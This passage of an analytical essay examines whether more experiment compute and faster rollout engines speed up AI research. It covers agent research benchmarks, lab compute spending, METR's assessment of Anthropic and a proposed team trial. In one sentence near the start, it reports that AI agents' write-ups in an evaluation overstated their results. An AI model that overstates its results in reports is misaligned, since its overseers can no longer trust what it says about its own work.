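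*TasteVal* gives agents the problem, while Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether they can come up with a new method when they have a budget for experiments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a machine-learning technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. None of the models compared had seen the paper that introduced it. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. The agents' write-ups also overstated the results.

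*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a similar failure. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the output. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tested agents on the whole process from idea to finished paper, likewise concludes that compute is not the bottleneck.

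These tests are good evidence that an experiment budget does not produce new methods by itself. They are less informative about a human team that already has good ideas and is waiting for GPUs. The budgets were also small for reinforcement learning. At $3 per GPU-hour, $4,000 buys 1,333 GPU-hours, enough for about one RL-Zero run. InnovationEval has also compared agents with only one human method so far, and that method may have been unusually hard to match.

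### The case that laboratories buy or reassign compute

A company that needs more experiments can buy more GPU time. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At fourfold growth per year, spending rises by a factor of 1.41 every three months. If prices and research's share of spending stayed the same, a speedup of up to 1.41 times that took engineers three months to build would therefore add no more compute than the company's normal growth over the same period.

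The leading AI developers can still buy more compute by taking a larger share of the existing supply, though not indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

A faster engine still helps a lab that buys more GPUs, because it also lets the new GPUs run 1.41 times as many experiments. But a company that can buy as much compute as it wants may instead run the same experiments for 29% less and spend the savings on something else. A university group with a fixed allocation doesn't have that choice, so the speedup is more likely to change how much research it can do.

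Companies can also move GPUs between projects quickly. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on its Astra models. In the following week, the GPU allocation for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%, while the allocation for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class work had held about a quarter of the allocation and that the total fell by about 2%.

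GPUs freed by a faster engine would probably not stand idle at OpenAI, because in this episode teams found other uses for most of the freed capacity within a week. The replacement work may have been less valuable, since researchers could presumably have asked for those GPUs earlier and the company had preferred to give them to Astra. GPUs freed by faster rollouts would also go to work that had previously been too low a priority.

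### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence on the pace of research at one company. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team examined internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

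METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

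The compute in Greenblatt's formula is not training compute, though, and there is little public evidence on experiment compute. Barlark reports that METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot check the reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

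The absence of a bottleneck could mean that research at Anthropic doesn't depend much on the number of experiments, or that it depends heavily on that number and Anthropic can supply as much compute as its researchers need. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for the second explanation.

The argument uses Greenblatt's formula. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas ready to test, so the company has a strong incentive to double its research compute. If it does, the pace of research doubles. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. If the same split is applied to METR's 80%, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration and research compute for 36%.

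Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. If labour became twice as productive but research compute rose only 1.23 times beyond its normal growth, AI would account for about 80% of the combined effect of labour and compute instead of 55%. The argument also assumes that extra compute always costs the same. If the price rises as a company moves GPUs from training or paying customers, the company will add less compute. According to Barlark's summary, Tadepalli thinks the price would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling for AI's share to reach 80%, and considers very slow reallocation implausible.

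The answer also affects how much AI must help researchers to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important and that compute grows no faster than before. Algorithms would then have to improve two to three times as fast, which would require labour to become four to nine times as productive. If research compute rose by the same factor as labour, each would need to rise only two- to threefold.

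A faster rollout engine raises effective research compute without buying more hardware, so it could be part of the acceleration at Anthropic, though probably a modest part. If algorithms improved 2.5 times as fast, a 1.41-fold gain across all research compute would explain about a sixth of the change, again on a logarithmic scale. The gain would also be hard to classify, because if an agent wrote the optimization, the extra experiments are AI's contribution even though researchers see them as additional compute.

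### Where the saved compute goes

These estimates assume that a team uses the saved GPU time for more runs of the same kind, but it may instead make each run larger, for example by training on harder problems that need longer reasoning. In RL-Zero, speculative decoding cut 43.7 seconds from a step. If the time for generation, log-probabilities and training grows in proportion to answer length, answers 42% longer would use up the whole saving, and the cluster would complete the same number of experiments as before. Long answers also decode more slowly, so the actual figure would be somewhat below 42%.

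A team could also train a model with roughly 1.4 times as many parameters for the same number of steps. Some methods show their value only at a larger scale. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and its benefits became clear only as models grew. A few large experiments can therefore be more useful than many small ones that give the wrong answer.

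**More answers per prompt.** A team that generates 16 answers to each prompt could generate 22. How many more groups would be useful, meaning that their scores differ, depends on how often the policy solves the problem:

| Success rate | Useful groups with 16 answers | Useful groups with 22 answers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.9% | 19.8% | 1.34 times |
| 10% | 81.5% | 90.2% | 1.11 times |
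| 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% | none |

The larger groups need 1.38 times as many answers. On the hardest problems, the number of useful groups rises by almost the same factor, but at a success rate of 10%, using the same compute for new prompts would produce more useful groups. The calculation leaves out another benefit of large groups, a less noisy estimate of each answer's advantage, but that benefit also shrinks as groups grow. The *IsoCompute Playbook*, a 2026 study of how to divide sampling compute in reinforcement learning, found that the best number of answers per problem rises with the compute budget and then levels off. Beyond that point, a team should use the savings for more training steps, more problems or another experiment.

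**More seeds.** With 1.41 times as many seeds per setting, the smallest difference that a comparison can detect falls by about 16%.

Counting completed experiments would leave out most of these benefits. The count would not change if a team used the time for longer rollouts or larger models, yet it would show the full 41% gain even if the team used it for unnecessary repeats.

### A direct test

No published study has measured whether faster rollouts make research faster. A company could test this by giving comparable research teams the same number of GPUs and randomly choosing which teams get the faster engine. The trial could follow METR's pilot study with the fine-tuning script, but the task would be a research problem with a hidden test, such as raising a model's score on unseen problems by a set amount.

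The company would record how many runs each team completed, how many GPU-hours each run used, and what the teams did with the time they saved. It would then compare how many weeks the teams took to reach the goal. If the teams with 1.41 times the experiment capacity finished 1.17 times as fast, the result would support an exponent of 0.45.

Such a small difference would be hard to detect because research teams vary a lot. If the time they need typically differs by a factor of about 1.5 (a standard deviation of 0.4 on a logarithmic scale), the sample-size formula used earlier for comparing engines gives about 105 teams per group. The test would be more practical with four times the GPUs, where the expected gain is 1.87-fold and seven teams per group would be enough. The company could use that result to estimate the exponent and then calculate the effect of a 1.41-fold gain, although the exponent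 might differ between small and large changes.

Companies could also publish more of the data they already have. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how compute is allocated. If those figures separated experiments from final training runs and serving customers, outsiders could check whether Anthropic's research compute rose as much as Tadepalli assumes.
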